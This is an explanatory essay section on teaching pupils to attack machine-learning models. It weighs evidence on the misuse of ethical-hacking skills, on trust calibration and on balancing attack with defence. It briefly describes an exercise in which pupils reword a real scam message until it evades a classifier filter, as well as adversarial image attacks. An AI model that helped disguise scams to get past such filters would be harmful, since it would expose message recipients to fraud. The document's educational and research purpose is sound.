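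Alashwali's own students, 39 women studying information systems at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia, liked learning by attacking. Their course asked each group to carry out an attack, such as cracking a wireless network's password, and to write about possible defences. All the groups managed this except one, which presented its attack only in theory. Of the 37 students who answered the question, 29 said the project had helped them understand security, and the same number said they would have found attacks hard to understand without carrying one out. These were only opinions, since the students had not tried learning the material without carrying out an attack.

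### Misuse

*The “Ethics” of Teaching Ethical Hacking* explains that some critics of attack exercises believe the skills draw students towards crime. Supporters usually reply that teaching ethics throughout the curriculum prepares students to behave well. Records from one university suggest that this reply is too optimistic.

*Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks* (Trabelsi, 2011) describes labs in which students learned to intercept network traffic and cut off other people's connections. Overall performance improved, but each time the students practised these attacks in an isolated laboratory, the number of malicious messages sent from their laptops over the university's ordinary network rose considerably. A later case study, *Teaching ethical hacking in information security curriculum*, covers three attacks that overload a service until it stops working, again in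 an isolated laboratory. According to Alashwali, about 85% of the students surveyed said they had tried the attack outside the laboratory.

Alashwali instead asked whether students might use their skills to cause damage or loss, for example by stealing passwords. Thirty of the 39 disagreed, four were neutral and five agreed. The two surveys are compatible, because a student who attacks a home router out of curiosity is working outside the laboratory but means no harm. Students may also not keep to the intentions they report. When Alashwali asked what would stop them from attacking real systems, 35 of 38 students chose religious reasons, 31 chose ethical ones and only 18 chose fear of the law. These answers from Saudi women may not hold elsewhere, but they suggest that a talk about legal penalties is not enough.

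The usual precautions are an isolated network, a signed pledge, a briefing on the law, and a rule that students attack only what they own or have permission to attack. Isolation prevents accidents, but the university's records show that it doesn't stop students from repeating an attack elsewhere. Alashwali's students all signed the pledge, so nobody can tell whether it made a difference. *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills* analysed student surveys and logs of malicious activity. It found a potentially high risk of illegal use but still strongly recommended attack labs, provided teachers combine them with ethical practice.

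How far these findings apply to attacks on models depends on the exercise. The students had learned to use tools that work on almost any poorly protected network, but a pupil who adds up grey cards or mislabels a robot's animals learns nothing they could use against a stranger. The risk is greater in one part of NeuralFortify, the browser platform from Yocam and colleagues, where pupils reword a real scam message until it gets past a filter. The model is small and runs on the pupil's own computer, but someone could still send the finished scam. Yocam and colleagues accept that every technical skill they teach can be used for good or harm, and conclude that a curriculum must also teach pupils when and why not to attack.

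For younger pupils, the teacher can reduce the risk by choosing a target that exists only in the lesson. The rule about permission is still worth teaching, because some pupils will try their tricks on the school's filters.

### More accurate trust or just less of it

A pupil who has watched a classifier mislabel a panda as a gibbon may conclude that AI is worthless. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes research by Dietvorst and colleagues on "algorithm aversion", in which people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

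Blanket distrust wastes many correct answers when a model is usually right. Suppose a classifier with 90% accuracy labels 20 ordinary photographs and gets two wrong. A pupil who rejects every answer catches both errors but also throws away 18 correct labels. Pupils should learn to reject wrong answers more often than right ones. Two experiments on language models, neither involving attacks, measured something close to this.

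Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a roughly four-minute text on how ChatGPT works and fails or a short general introduction. The 36 students in the analysis then worked on eight mathematics puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong for half the puzzles.

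*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15. Some attended a two-hour workshop where they learned how language models fail and practised predicting whether a prompt would work, checking the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

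| Study and group | Accepted good suggestions | Accepted poor suggestions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, general introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| Puppart and Aru, text on failures | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 |
| Clerc and colleagues, no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 |
| Clerc and colleagues, workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 |

The "suggestions" are ChatGPT's answers in the first study and prompts in the second, so results should only be compared within each study. The Estonian students who read about failures became more suspicious but no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. They ignored significantly more correct advice, while their small drop in accepting wrong advice could easily be due to chance. The French pupils who attended the workshop mainly rejected more of the poor prompts. Their ability to tell good prompts from poor ones showed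 no statistically significant change, but their ability to tell good chatbot answers from poor ones did. After accepting a poor prompt, they also asked follow-up questions 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils.

The studies' results may differ because the workshop gave pupils practice in checking, whereas the text only warned them, but the studies also differed in age, task and length of teaching. The French school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The Estonian sample was small, and Puppart and Aru removed five students who had skimmed the text.

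*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that AI lessons should aim for this kind of calibration rather than for more or less trust. It also claims that novices tend to reject AI altogether, but the Estonian students who had read only the introduction still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. A class may well contain some pupils who trust AI too much and others who trust it too little, and a dramatic attack could help the first group but deepen the second group's distrust.

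An explanation may soften the reaction. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, who found that people quickly lost trust in an automated aid after seeing it err, but trusted and relied on it more when they learned why it made errors. More trust is an improvement only if the aid deserves it, so an explanation of an attacked classifier should include when to expect the failure. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network described earlier classified most clean photographs correctly but misclassified every one attacked at 8/255. Pupils could discuss why this matters little for sorting holiday pictures, which nobody has much reason to attack, but matters a great deal for a filter that scammers want to get past.

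Researchers could measure the effect of an attack lesson by having pupils accept or reject a mixture of right and wrong labels before and after it. They should not simply ask pupils whether they trust the model, because children differ in what they call trustworthy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. Some made chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what they were built to do. Younger learners tended to use the word in this sense, while older ones associated it with openness and appropriate confidence.

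### Attack without defence

Yocam and colleagues complain that Breakable Machine teaches pupils to break a model but not to defend it. Computer-security teachers have reached a similar view, and *Ethical hacking in information security curricula* (2016) recommends teaching attack and defence together, alongside lectures. A pupil who only attacks models may think that developers are careless, without learning that many possible fixes have drawbacks.

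The scam filter in NeuralFortify shows, with very little mathematics, that catching more scams can mean blocking more harmless messages. The filter gives each message a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Yocam and colleagues tested a similar filter on 1,673 messages. With the threshold at 0.3, it blocked 15 harmless messages and missed 18 scams. At 0.7, it blocked only two harmless messages but missed 36 scams. Pupils who have just disguised a scam have to choose the threshold themselves, and can argue about whether blocking a grandparent's message is worse than letting a scam through.

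A teacher with only one lesson may not have time to cover defence. Even then, the class could spend five minutes on how the owner might notice the attack. For the leg-counting robot, pupils could suggest having a second person check each label, and then consider who would do this for a million labels.

### Pupils' faces

Spoofing a classifier with one's own face raises problems that altering digits does not. Breakable Machine deletes pupils' pictures after the session, but this doesn't help a pupil who has just been labelled "bear" with 95% confidence on a projected screen in front of the class. Classmates may repeat the label for weeks, even though it isn't evidence of anything about the pupil. Some pupils also can't play as freely, because they can't remove their glasses or don't want to remove a headscarf for a score.

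Pointing the camera at objects avoids this, and a puppet that the class dresses up would keep the fun of the costumes. If pupils use their faces, participation should be voluntary, and the labels should include nothing that could serve as an insult. Researchers who study such lessons need to be at least as careful. Clerc and colleagues obtained consent from parents and agreement from the pupils, and never collected the pupils' conversations with the chatbot. A study of spoofing could record the labels and scores without keeping the pictures.
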